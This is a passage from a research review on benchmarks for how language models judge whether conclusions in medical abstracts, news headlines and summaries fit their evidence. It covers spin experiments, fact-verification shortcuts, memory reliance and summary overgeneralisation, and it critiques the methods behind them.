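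The answers to the mock exams come from medical teachers. The official answers to the national exams are not public, so the researchers worked them out with a general practitioner. Each question has five options, any number of which can be right, and a model must select exactly the right set. With the full article, GPT-4.1 did this for 49% of questions, or 53% when the prompt asked it to reason first. The open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 54% at its high reasoning setting. Under a partial-credit scheme modelled on the exam's own marking, both scored 0.71, against a pass mark of 0.70.

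The models did worst on questions about a study's limitations, and also did poorly on those about statistics. The statistics scores may be unfairly low because the models saw only the text of each article, and much of the statistical information is in the figures.

Of these datasets, CareMedEval comes closest to what a careful reader of medical research does, and its questions were written to test people. However, it cannot show whether a model is too suspicious. A question about a study's main limitation assumes that there is one, so a model that finds fault with everything is not penalized. Models' scores also fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points when they were not given the article, which suggests that they answered many of the questions from general knowledge, from memories of the article or from hints in the answer options.

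### Guessing the label from the claim

A model can score well on a dataset of claims and evidence by guessing from the wording of the claim, without comparing it to the evidence. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT, an early language model, on FEVER's claims without the evidence. It chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer.

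To see what gave the answers away, they ranked two-word phrases by a measure called local mutual information:

LMI(phrase, label) = p(phrase, label) × log [p(label | phrase) / p(label)]

The first factor is how often the phrase and the label occur together, and the second is how much the phrase raises the odds of that label. For "refuted", the top phrase was "did not". Of the training claims containing it, 83% had that label, compared with about 20% of all training claims. "Failed to" and "unable to" were rarer but predicted the label even more strongly, at 88% each. This pattern came from how annotators wrote the false claims. During trials, Thorne and colleagues had noticed that most annotators struggled to negate a claim without just adding "not", and had redesigned the annotation screen to discourage it.

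Schuster and colleagues then built a test in which wording is useless. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second pair stating the opposite facts, and then crossed the two:

| | Evidence: he played for the Lakers for 13 seasons | Evidence: he played only for the Giants |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | Refuted | Supported |
| Claim: Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | Supported | Refuted |

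Every claim now appears once with each label, so a model that ignores the evidence can do no better than chance. Three systems that had scored between 81% and 86% on ordinary FEVER pairs scored between 56% and 59% on the new ones. Giving more weight to training examples that broke the pattern, such as true claims containing "did not", raised BERT's score from 58.3% to 61.6% on the new pairs but lowered it from 86.2% to 84.6% on the ordinary ones.

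Other datasets besides FEVER have this problem. In SciFact, according to *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024), the contradicted claims are negations of the original ones, whereas HealthVer, a dataset on Covid-19, uses false claims from the real world. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) found that two datasets of real claims could also be partly solved from the claim alone, and attributed this to the political viewpoints in the data. On one test in *X-FACT* (2021), a multilingual dataset, a model that saw only the claim slightly outperformed one that also saw search results. Careful construction can reduce the effect, as in *AmbiFC* (2021), whose labels were harder to guess without evidence than those in earlier datasets.

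A dataset of overstated conclusions could easily have the same flaw. If the unsupported conclusions contain words such as "breakthrough" and the supported ones are full of "may" and "suggests", a model will learn to flag confident prose. It would then flag confident conclusions that strong results justify and miss modestly worded ones that the data contradict.

### Answering from memory

Large language models can also get a verdict right without using the evidence, by recalling the answer from training. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given no evidence, chose the right verdict for 53.2% of AVeriTeC claims. InFact, a system that gives the same model web articles, reached 72.4%.

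In *Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge of scientific claims separately from the ability to read evidence. They gave models and 23 college students 138 claims and asked whether each was true. GPT-4o was right 90% of the time and the students 71%. In a second task, they supplied an abstract and asked whether it supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. On the refuting abstracts, GPT-4o's F1 without worked examples was 0.55, hardly better than the students' 0.53. GPT-4o was much less reliable at judging what an abstract showed than at judging whether a claim was true.

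Two reasoning models also leaned towards disbelief on the first task. OpenAI's o1 called 39% of the true claims false and DeepSeek-R1 called 32% false, compared with 8% for GPT-4o. Like the thinking models that Li and colleagues tested, the two reasoning models seem to have treated doubt as a reason to reject a claim.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, developed a test for reliance on memory, which they call Fact-Ablated Evaluation. It works as follows:

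1. The model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It returns a label and the numbers of the sentences it relied on.
2. The researchers delete those sentences and ask about the same claim again.
3. They delete whatever the model cites this time and ask once more, until they have made four rounds of deletions.

Suppose the claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, and the model cites a sentence that says so. If that sentence is removed, the model should change its verdict to "not enough information". Llama 3, a small open model, sometimes kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence instead.

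Deng and colleagues summarise the results in three scores. If a₀ is the share of claims labelled correctly at the start and aᵣ is the share that still get the same correct label after r deletions, then:

- Immediate Sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀
- End-State Retention = 1 − a₄/a₀
- Ideal Offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4

A higher score is better on all three, so the name "retention" is confusing. The table reports the first two in reverse, as how much of the original accuracy remained on FEVER, so lower is better for those two.

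| Model | Accuracy with all the evidence | Share surviving one deletion | Share surviving four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on FEVER | 96% | 89% | 89% |

The last row is the most worrying because ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 13 points but nearly eliminated the model's dependence on evidence. This is probably because the researchers left out the claims that FEVER labels "not enough information", so the fine-tuned model never saw an example in which that was the right answer. The same paper's training method, REAL, adds such examples by pairing each claim with a version of the text that lacks the relevant evidence.

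A document can support a claim in several places, so a model that keeps its verdict after losing one sentence may justifiably be relying on another rather than on memory. This probably explains part of the pattern on SciFact, where GPT-4o-mini kept 37% of its accuracy after the first deletion but only 1% after all four. The last column of the table is therefore better evidence of memory than the one before it. When the models changed their answers, they rarely switched between "supported" and "refuted", so the falls in accuracy mostly reflect changes to "not enough information".

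The scores can also be misleadingly high for a model that avoids definite answers. A model that always answered "not enough information" would have a perfect Ideal Offset. On a set of climate claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an Ideal Offset of 94% but labelled only 49% of the claims correctly when given all the evidence.

If researchers adapting the method to mismatches deleted the results from the fulvestrant abstract, its conclusion would still be unsupported, so a model that objects to everything would still be right to object. They would have to replace the results with ones that justify the conclusion, such as a narrow interval that stays within a margin set in advance, and check that the model stops objecting.

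### Which mismatches have a dataset

The table lists the kinds of mismatch described so far and the dataset that comes closest to testing each. It omits FEVER, AVeriTeC and CLAIM-BENCH because none of them measures how well a document's conclusion fits its own evidence. It also omits papers with planted errors because they test for contradictions that researchers inserted.

The kinds of mismatch missing from existing datasets are mostly ones that medical researchers have counted by hand for years, so some of the labelling already exists. Sumner and colleagues, for instance, coded the causal wording of hundreds of press releases and the papers behind them. Their coding could become a dataset that includes sound examples as well as mismatches.

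| Kind of mismatch | Closest dataset | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The headline promises something the article does not contain | The Korean headline dataset by Yoon and colleagues | Exaggerated headlines above coherent articles |
| The headline and picture omit context that the article gives | MM-Misleading | Borderline cases, and articles that are themselves misleading |
| The wording is stronger than the results | RIGOURATE | Ratings by experts, and fields other than machine learning |
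| The study's design or statistics are too weak for its conclusion | CareMedEval | A verdict on the conclusion itself, and a measure of false alarms |
| The cited study found something else | SciFact | Real citation errors, since its contradicted claims are negations |
| The claim is wider than the sample | RIGOURATE, in part | A separate label for this fault |
| A nonsignificant result becomes a benefit or proof of equivalence | None, apart from the few abstracts that Boutron and colleagues rewrote | |
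| A secondary result stands in for the primary one | None | |
| The wording is causal and the evidence is a correlation | None | |
| A relative figure hides a small absolute one | None | |

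## Experiments that change the framing while the study stays the same

Models can be tested the way Boutron and colleagues tested doctors, using the neutral abstracts they wrote for that experiment. Researchers can give a model two versions of one abstract (a matched pair) and check whether its assessment of the treatment changes. If it changes a lot, the model is probably responding to how the authors presented the trial.

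### Thirty cancer trials, each described twice

Yun and colleagues used 30 spun abstracts of cancer trials and the 30 neutral versions from *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. Each trial compared two groups, enrolled at least 100 patients and found no significant difference on any primary outcome. Each neutral version is within 25 words of the original's length. Both versions call the treatments "treatment A" and "comparator B", and neither has a title or authors' names.

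The team gave all 60 abstracts to 22 models. Seven were commercial, eight were general-purpose open models, and seven were open models with extra medical training. For the first task, the team briefly explained spin in the prompt and asked whether the abstract contained it, yes or no. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The models averaged 67%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 58 of the 60 abstracts right (97%). The models near 50% gave the same answer every time. Medical training didn't help, since the medical models averaged 63% and the general-purpose open ones 64%.

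The team then asked the models the same five questions that the clinicians had answered, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The main question was whether treatment A would benefit patients. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. The difference for clinicians was 0.71 points, and all 22 models exceeded it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could nearly always identify spin when asked, but it still rated the treatments 2.50 points higher when the abstract contained it.

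The human figure is imprecise, but even the top of its confidence interval is far below the models' average. The clinicians also gave low ratings, averaging 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. Spin swayed patients and carers more in the news experiments by Boutron and colleagues, although those participants read different texts.

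### Other tests of detection

A different prompt and model did much better at detecting spin. Perlis (2025), in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its categories. Perlis tested the method four times on each of 60 reference abstracts, citing Boutron's experiment as their source. The model caught all the spun abstracts and wrongly flagged 9% of the neutral ones.

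Perlis then applied it to 663 abstracts from three psychiatry journals, and it flagged 296 (45%). If its error rates were the same as on the reference abstracts, the true figure would be about 39%. The rates may well have been different, since the reference abstracts all describe failed trials and the psychiatry abstracts include successful ones, which could be harder for a model to judge.

Prompts that make a model stricter can backfire. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) studied outcome switching, which means reporting a different outcome from the one a trial was designed to test. They gave small open models pairs of outcomes and asked whether the reported one matched the planned one. A vote among three models was right for 90% of 2,496 pairs, compared with 79% for always answering "different".

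The models had sometimes accepted partial matches, such as a report of only one of two planned measurements, so the researchers changed the prompt to require every component. Llama 3 8B then recognised only 33% of the true matches, down from 58%. As a detector of outcome switching, it would have wrongly flagged about two thirds of the properly reported outcomes.

All the models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones would probably detect spin more reliably, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results suggest that better detection doesn't necessarily stop a model from being swayed by it.

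### Spin carries over into simple summaries

Yun and colleagues also asked each model to explain the abstracts in words a fifth grader could understand. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. Treatments scored higher when the summary came from a spun abstract, by 3.59 points with GPT-4o Mini and 2.47 with Claude. The differences for the abstracts themselves were 3.57 and 2.50, so simplifying the text removed almost none of the effect.

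For example, the medical model OpenBioLLM 70B summarised a spun and a neutral abstract of the same trial, which compared a treatment with observation alone in 359 patients with brain tumours. Both summaries correctly say that the treatment did not help patients live longer or stay independent longer. The summary of the spun abstract ends by saying that the treatment lowered the risk of the tumours returning, while the summary of the neutral abstract ends by saying that it was no better than observation for most outcomes. Both summaries are faithful to their sources, but they leave different impressions.

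Two models, and no human readers, rated the summaries. Both models are easily swayed by spin, so the figures probably overstate how much an expert's opinion would change.

### Prompts that shrink the gap

The team tried three prompts to make the models more careful. The first included the model's own earlier answer about whether the abstract contained spin. The second included the correct answer instead. In the third, the team asked the model to decide whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the trial in the same reply. In all three prompts, the team also told the model that an abstract with spin deserves more scepticism.

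The table shows how much higher the average rating was for spun abstracts than for neutral ones. A negative number means the neutral version scored higher.

| Question | Clinicians | Models, ordinary prompt | Told their own label | Told the true label | Detect, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 0.71 | 3.38 | 2.59 | 1.94 | 1.14 |
| How rigorous was the study? | −0.59 | 0.28 | −0.25 | −1.43 | −0.64 |
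| How important is the study? | −0.38 | 1.26 | 0.77 | −0.45 | 0.67 |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 0.77 | 2.21 | 1.36 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 0.64 | 2.96 | 2.15 | 1.09 | 1.12 |

Detecting and then rating brought the models close to the clinicians on most questions. But a smaller gap doesn't prove better judgement. If a prompt halved every rating, a pair rated 7 and 3 would become 3.5 and 1.5, and the gap would shrink from 4 to 2 even if the model understood the trial no better.

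The averages in the table are differences, so they can't rule this out, but the paper gives GPT-4o Mini's individual ratings for one pair. The trial tested whether adding a second procedure to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, would find more precancerous changes.

| Prompt | Rating with spin | Rating without spin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Told its own label | 7 | 2 | 5 |
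| Told the true label | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Detect, then rate | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The neutral abstract lost a point under all three prompts, even when the model was told that this abstract contained no spin. Under the most successful prompt, the spun abstract kept 57% of its original rating and the neutral one 67%, so the model came close to marking both down by the same proportion. This is only one pair of abstracts and one model, and the pattern might not hold elsewhere, but it shows why the separate scores matter.

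The rigour ratings raise a similar concern. Models that were told the true label rated the spun version's methods 1.43 points lower, although both versions describe the same trial. The clinicians also gave lower ratings, but the models' drop was more than twice as large, which suggests that the word "spin" lowered their assessment of the whole study.

### When the two versions report different results

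A matched pair isolates the effect of wording only if both versions contain the same information, and some of Boutron's pairs differ in content. The spun colposcopy abstract highlights women with mildly abnormal test results, among whom the combined approach correctly found disease in 14.4% and colposcopy alone in 11.4%. The neutral version gives the rates for all the women, 21.8% and 19.9%, with a P value of .143.

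A reader who sees a significant result for a subgroup has some reason to rate the treatment higher than a reader who sees a nonsignificant result for everyone. A very careful reader might notice that the subgroup's P value of .035 comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the hoped-for direction, and that an ordinary two-sided test would give about .07. Even so, part of GPT-4o Mini's drop from 7 to 3 is a reasonable response to different data.

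The fulvestrant pair has the same problem, since the neutral version adds data on deaths and omits the rates of clinical benefit. This problem is hard to avoid because selective reporting is itself a form of spin. The ASCO Post lists incomplete results for the primary outcome and missing safety data among the examples of spin in Boutron's abstracts, and an editor can correct those only by adding figures.

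The team later repeated the experiment on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. This time GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions, presumably from the abstracts alone, in which case it could not have added results from the full papers. The average gap in rated benefit fell to 1.99 points. Perhaps that is closer to the effect of wording alone, but GPT-4o may also have left in some of the spin. Detection accuracy also fell, to 60%. Giving the models their own labels no longer narrowed the gap (2.00), but giving them the true labels cut it to 1.05.

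### What matched texts can prove

If two texts contain the same facts and a model consistently rates one higher, the presentation caused the difference. Reading a model's summaries of ordinary articles can't provide evidence this strong. Researchers also don't need to know the right rating, because it should be the same for both versions.

For the same reason, a matched pair can't show that a model judged the evidence correctly. Yun's test, like Boutron's experiment on clinicians, includes only failed trials, so it can't detect a model that rates every treatment low. The invented ratings below show what adding successful trials would reveal.

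| Kind of reader | Failed trial, bold wording | Failed trial, cautious wording | Successful trial, bold wording | Successful trial, cautious wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the wording | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Distrusts everything | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Judges the evidence | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

Readers who distrust everything and readers who judge the evidence look identical in the first two columns, the only ones Yun's experiment covers. A rating also can't show whether a model would tell anyone about the problem. The model might notice that a conclusion is unsupported, lower its rating and still repeat the conclusion in a summary.

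Researchers can produce much larger sets of matched texts by starting from a study's results instead of its abstract. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, did this for 8,485 machine-learning papers:

1. GPT-4o-mini extracted each paper's methods and results and left out the authors' narrative.
2. A language model wrote 30 abstracts from that extract in 30 different personas, ranging from very cautious to very promotional. In the set used to build the scale, each was within 15 words of the original's length.
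3. GPT-4o compared abstracts two at a time and chose the one that made stronger claims.
4. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each persona and each original abstract.

The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their matches. Each abstract has a strength π, and the chance that abstract A beats abstract B is:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

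An abstract with three times the strength of another should therefore win 75% of their comparisons. Abstracts by the most cautious persona beat the authors' own 14% of the time, and those by the most assertive persona did so 94% of the time, so abstracts of the same results can differ widely in strength.

The personas could still choose which results to mention, so the information may differ here too. The scores also measure boldness whether or not the results justify it, so an author with a spectacular result and one with a trivial result could get the same high score. Qiu and colleagues were studying how scientists write, but abstracts like theirs, combined with a judgement of how strong each paper's results are, could fill all four columns of the table above.

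*Style over Substance?* (2026) applied a similar idea to models acting as peer reviewers. The researchers rewrote papers to sound more or less confident while keeping the scientific content the same. The models clearly preferred the confident versions, and the strengths and weaknesses they listed in their reviews also changed.

### Showing the model more or less of the same abstract

Another way to avoid the problems of rewriting is to leave the text unchanged and vary how much of it the model sees. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) studied 250 randomly chosen cancer trials from seven leading journals, published between 2005 and 2023. Each trial had two groups and a single primary outcome. Two of the researchers recorded whether each trial had met that outcome, and they agreed on 97% of the trials before discussion.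 There were 146 successes and 104 failures.

Three OpenAI models then answered the same question using different parts of the abstract. The table gives the share of trials each model classified correctly.

| What the model saw | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions only | 87% | 87% | 92% |
| Methods and conclusions | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Methods, results and conclusions | 90% | 94% | 97% |
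| Title and full abstract | 90% | 93% | 97% |

The two stronger models improved when given the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not, so it may have been relying on the conclusions even when it had the numbers.

Koechli and colleagues were most interested in the ten failed trials that o1 classified as successes from the conclusions alone but as failures from the full abstract. If the conclusions mislead a capable model, they might also mislead a human reader. In six of the ten trials, the conclusions did not mention the primary outcome. One reported an improvement in a subgroup, and one mixed primary and secondary outcomes without distinguishing them.

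The other two were false alarms. Their conclusions correctly named the better treatment, but o1 couldn't tell from the conclusions alone that this was the comparison treatment. For comparison, the researchers looked at ten failed trials that o1 had classified correctly from the conclusions, and seven of those reported the failure plainly. One researcher categorised the trials and apparently knew which group each came from, which may have influenced the results.

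This method finds much less spin than human coders do. Excluding the two false alarms, it flagged 8 of 104 failed trials (8%), whereas coders usually find spin in about half of such abstracts or more. Part of the difference may be because leading journals edit their abstracts more strictly. But the method also detects only conclusions that hide the main result, so it misses any that admit the primary outcome failed and then oversell something else.

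Unlike Yun's experiment, this one includes successful trials, so a model that distrusts everything would do badly. With the full abstract, o1 recognised 97% of the successes and GPT-4o 91%. At least for this narrow question, o1 wasn't getting the failures right by assuming that every trial had failed. But recognising that the fulvestrant trial missed its primary outcome is much easier than explaining why "at least as effective" doesn't follow.

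### Alarming and reassuring headlines

Newer models also respond to framing in the news. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) first examined how often Chinese news headlines use strong framing. They coded 63,926 headlines published by three outlets between January and September 2026 on a five-level scale. The top two levels cover headlines that use suspense or threat, or that combine several forms of manipulation.

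These made up 6.8% of headlines from Xinhua, the state news agency, 10.1% from China News Service and 17.2% from the regional site Jingchu Net. Health had the largest share of any topic, at 25.2%, compared with 7.3% for finance. About a fifth of all headlines used a striking number for effect. None of these figures measures how often a headline misrepresented its article, because a frightening headline can be accurate.

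The researchers wrote five headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events. One headline was objective, one used a negative verb, one combined emotional wording with an approximate number, one was positive, and one restated the event in the passive voice. Four Chinese models rated on a five-point scale how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was.

Emotional headlines raised the severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, depending on the model, and positive headlines lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. The results for misleadingness were similar for real and invented events, so the models were probably not relying on memorized news. But an approximate number gives less information than an exact one, so emotional language may not explain the whole effect.

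Zhou and Zhang also found 29 pairs of headlines, each with one objective and one manipulative headline. In these pairs, the manipulative headline raised severity by only 0.19 to 0.54 points, which suggests that the headlines written for the experiment exaggerate the effect of ordinary ones.

The models also rated slanted headlines as more misleading. A reader who notices manipulation should do the same, though Zhou and Zhang count it as another sign that framing sways the models. Twenty human participants rated headlines with a negative verb 0.76 points more misleading than objective ones, while the models' differences ranged from 0.33 to 1.06. The concern is the severity ratings, which should not have changed because the event was equally serious whatever the headline. All four models also rated positive headlines as less misleading than negative or emotional ones, which is worrying for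 medical research, where spin is positive.

Giving the models the full article reduced the shift in severity by 54% to 80%. If those percentages apply to the emotional headlines, a shift of about 0.16 to 0.35 points remained. The researchers report that all four reductions were statistically significant, but they didn't account for the similarity between ratings of the same event, so the estimates are less certain than they appear.

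The article probably helped because it described what had happened. But it also made the headline a much smaller part of the text, which alone could have weakened the headline's influence. To separate the two explanations, researchers could pair an alarming headline with an article that justifies it. A model that uses the evidence should then keep its severity rating high.

### Recognising a slant and undoing it

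A model that notices a source's slant might be expected to write a more neutral summary. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, tested something close to this. Liu took 60 English news articles and had the model GLM-5.2 rewrite each in nine ways, which gave 540 slanted versions. The rewrites changed one of three things:

- The wording, by adding two, four or six words or phrases that praise or criticise someone.
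- The grammar, by making a person or organisation more or less prominent in a sentence without changing who did what.
- The order, by moving information up or down the article.

The facts had to stay the same, and GLM-5.2 recorded every edit. Three other models then read the articles, including the 60 originals, with a warning that there might be nothing wrong. Each model had to name the type of slant and say whether it was favourable or unfavourable. Each was then shown its own answer and rewrote the article as neutrally as possible.

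The table gives the main results. The first column is an estimate worked out from the published scores for the "no problem" answer.

| Model | Slanted articles flagged | Original articles flagged | Type and direction both right | Edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 33% | 17% | 13% | 4.4% |
| Qwen-Plus | about 40% | 25% | 13% | 6.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | about 80% | 75% | 31% | 5.4% |

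Kimi caught the most slanted articles, but it flagged the originals almost as often, so a reader would learn very little from its warnings. DeepSeek missed about two thirds of the slanted articles, but its flags are better evidence that something is wrong. Some of the false alarms may be correct, since Liu treated ordinary news articles as neutral and the journalists who wrote them may have slanted them.

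The models reversed few of the edits when rewriting. Even when a model had correctly named both the type and the direction of the slant, it reversed only 75 of 1,052 edits (7.1%), compared with 4.9% otherwise. Recognising the slant may not explain any of this small difference, because heavier slants were easier both to recognise and to undo. Changes in the order of information were the hardest to reverse, with success rates between 1.2% and 3.8%.

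These figures probably understate how well the models did. The models never saw the original article, and there are many neutral ways to tell a story. For example, if GLM-5.2 had changed "criticised" to "attacked", a model might write "objected to", which is neutral but may not count as a reversal. Order is an even stricter test, since a model can't know which paragraph originally came first. The scores only track the recorded edits, whereas human readers could have judged whether the rewritten articles still seemed slanted.

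Letting the models reason before answering didn't solve the problem. On the most heavily slanted articles, the share of edits reversed rose by 2.5 percentage points for DeepSeek, fell by 2.1 for Qwen and stayed the same for Kimi. All three got worse at identifying the direction of the slant, and Kimi's accuracy dropped by 29 points.

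## Studies of the summaries that models write

A model that can detect spin in an abstract when asked may still write a misleading summary of it. People usually ask only for the summary, so several teams have studied ordinary output, including summaries of research papers, news stories and company reports, and chatbots' answers about current events.

### Conclusions broader than the paper's

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. Two coders marked a text as "generalised" if its findings included at least one of these:

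- A generic claim, which describes a whole category without any quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A claim in the present tense. "The treatment was effective" describes one study, while "the treatment is effective" describes the world.
- A recommendation, such as that doctors should offer the treatment.

A model overgeneralised if its summary contained such a claim and the original did not. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing who or what had written them and agreed closely with the first two (kappas of 0.79 to 0.95).

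All ten models summarised the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which were already generalised. The table shows how many of each model's summaries were generalised. The "accuracy prompt" told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
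| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made every model except Claude worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. It is also possible that the accuracy prompt produced longer summaries, which had more chances to include a broad claim, and one such claim is enough for a text to count as generalised. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised summary by 76%.

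Some of the changes are serious. One abstract concluded that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people on certain other treatments. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. Other changes are trivial. An abstract said that coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.

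The measure counts both changes equally, and tense seems to decide most cases. In the detailed figures for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. This explains why the effect nearly disappears for the general science journals. In those journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts were already generalised, and under the ordinary prompt the older models produced between 83 and 91 generalised summaries. Medical journals tend to report results in the past tense, which leaves a model more room to overgeneralise by this measure. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend prompts that enforce the past tense, but such a prompt would improve the score even if the claims stayed just as strong.

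The researchers also recommend Claude, because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This repeats the mistake in the fulvestrant abstract. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries included twice as many generalised texts as the original abstracts did (P = .064). ChatGPT-4.5 produced one more than Claude (P = .047) and is listed among the six models that overgeneralised. Neither value meets the researchers' threshold of .025 for this analysis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than most of the others, but the figures don't show that the Claude models avoided overgeneralising.

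The researchers compared the models' summaries of full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new studies for other doctors. The odds that a summary was generalised were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* and the paper's own abstract both describe this as "nearly five times as likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 20% of the experts' summaries were generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at 55%, which is less than three times the experts' rate.

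### When the abstract is the standard

Peters and Chin-Yee treated the original text as correct and counted departures from it, without judging whether any of the conclusions were justified. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get what the authors said, and their standard is reasonable for that purpose.

The abstract is a poor standard for finding mismatches, because a summary that repeats an abstract's overclaim gets no penalty. If an abstract said "is effective" without justification and a model's summary narrowed the claim to what the trial had found, the coders would record an undergeneralisation, the opposite of an overclaim. Developers who use abstracts as training targets for summarisers face the same problem.

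The standard can also make a model look worse than it is. One abstract reported that blood clots after hip or knee surgery were significantly more common with aspirin than with enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective" at preventing them. This counted as an overgeneralisation, but it is a fair reading of a randomised comparison.

The paper measured whether conclusions were broader than the original's, not whether they were wrong. Utrecht University's announcement nevertheless says that chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, a figure that comes from one model under the accuracy prompt.

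Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the newer models in the study overgeneralised more than the older ones. The newest models date from early 2025, and the trend may not have continued since then, so the study's rates are not reliable estimates for current models.

### Framing in news summaries

A summary can slant a story without making a broader claim. To study this, Pastorino and Moosavi (2026), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, took 15,499 summaries of BBC articles from collections published in 2024. Twenty-seven systems, from small early models to GPT-4 and Claude, had written the summaries. Pastorino and Moosavi counted a summary as framed if it presented the story through a recognisable interpretation, for instance by blaming someone, using loaded words or stressing one side.

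In one case, a BBC writer reported a study's finding that shops in South Africa sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary described a "growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals", which added the scandal and left out the study's finding.

Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert then labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert on uncertain cases, and agreed with the vote moderately well (a kappa of 0.616). Of the summaries that the models had called framed, the experts agreed on 77.8%. They also found framing in 16.3% of those that the models had called unframed. The researchers used these rates to correct their totals:

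corrected rate = 0.778 × f + 0.163 × (1 − f)

Here f is the share of summaries that the three models called framed. The corrected rate therefore always lies between 16% and 78%. Human-written summaries had a corrected rate of about 53% for politics and 31% for health and science, which means the models had called roughly 60% and 24% of them framed. Many of the larger models exceeded the human rates on both topics. Small models often had lower rates, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation.

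The experts checked only summaries written by models, so it is an assumption that the same correction works for human writing. If the three models were more likely to detect framing in another model's prose than in a journalist's, the comparison would be unfair.

This benchmark does not test whether a summary's interpretation fits the evidence in the article. A summary that kept a reporter's unjustified slant and one that invented a slant would both count as framed. A summary that warned that the article's figures did not support its headline would probably count as framed too, because the warning is also an evaluation. Developers who tried to lower the framing rate could end up discouraging such warnings.

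### Summaries that change a decision

Omissions matter most when they would change what a reader does. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with newer models and documents from 100 of the largest American companies. The documents were 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers discuss results and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each to 20 bullet points, about 4% of the original length.

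Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the full document or the summary. Each estimated the probability that the company's shares would fall more than 5%, rise more than 5%, or do neither over the next quarter. A "flip" means the outcome the model rated most likely changed when it read the summary instead of the document. A model can give different answers to the same document, so the researchers also measured how often the answer changed when a model read the full document again.

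| What the model read | Flips, filings | Flips, investor calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A summary from an ordinary prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary from a prompt that asked for context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, chosen by checking them against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

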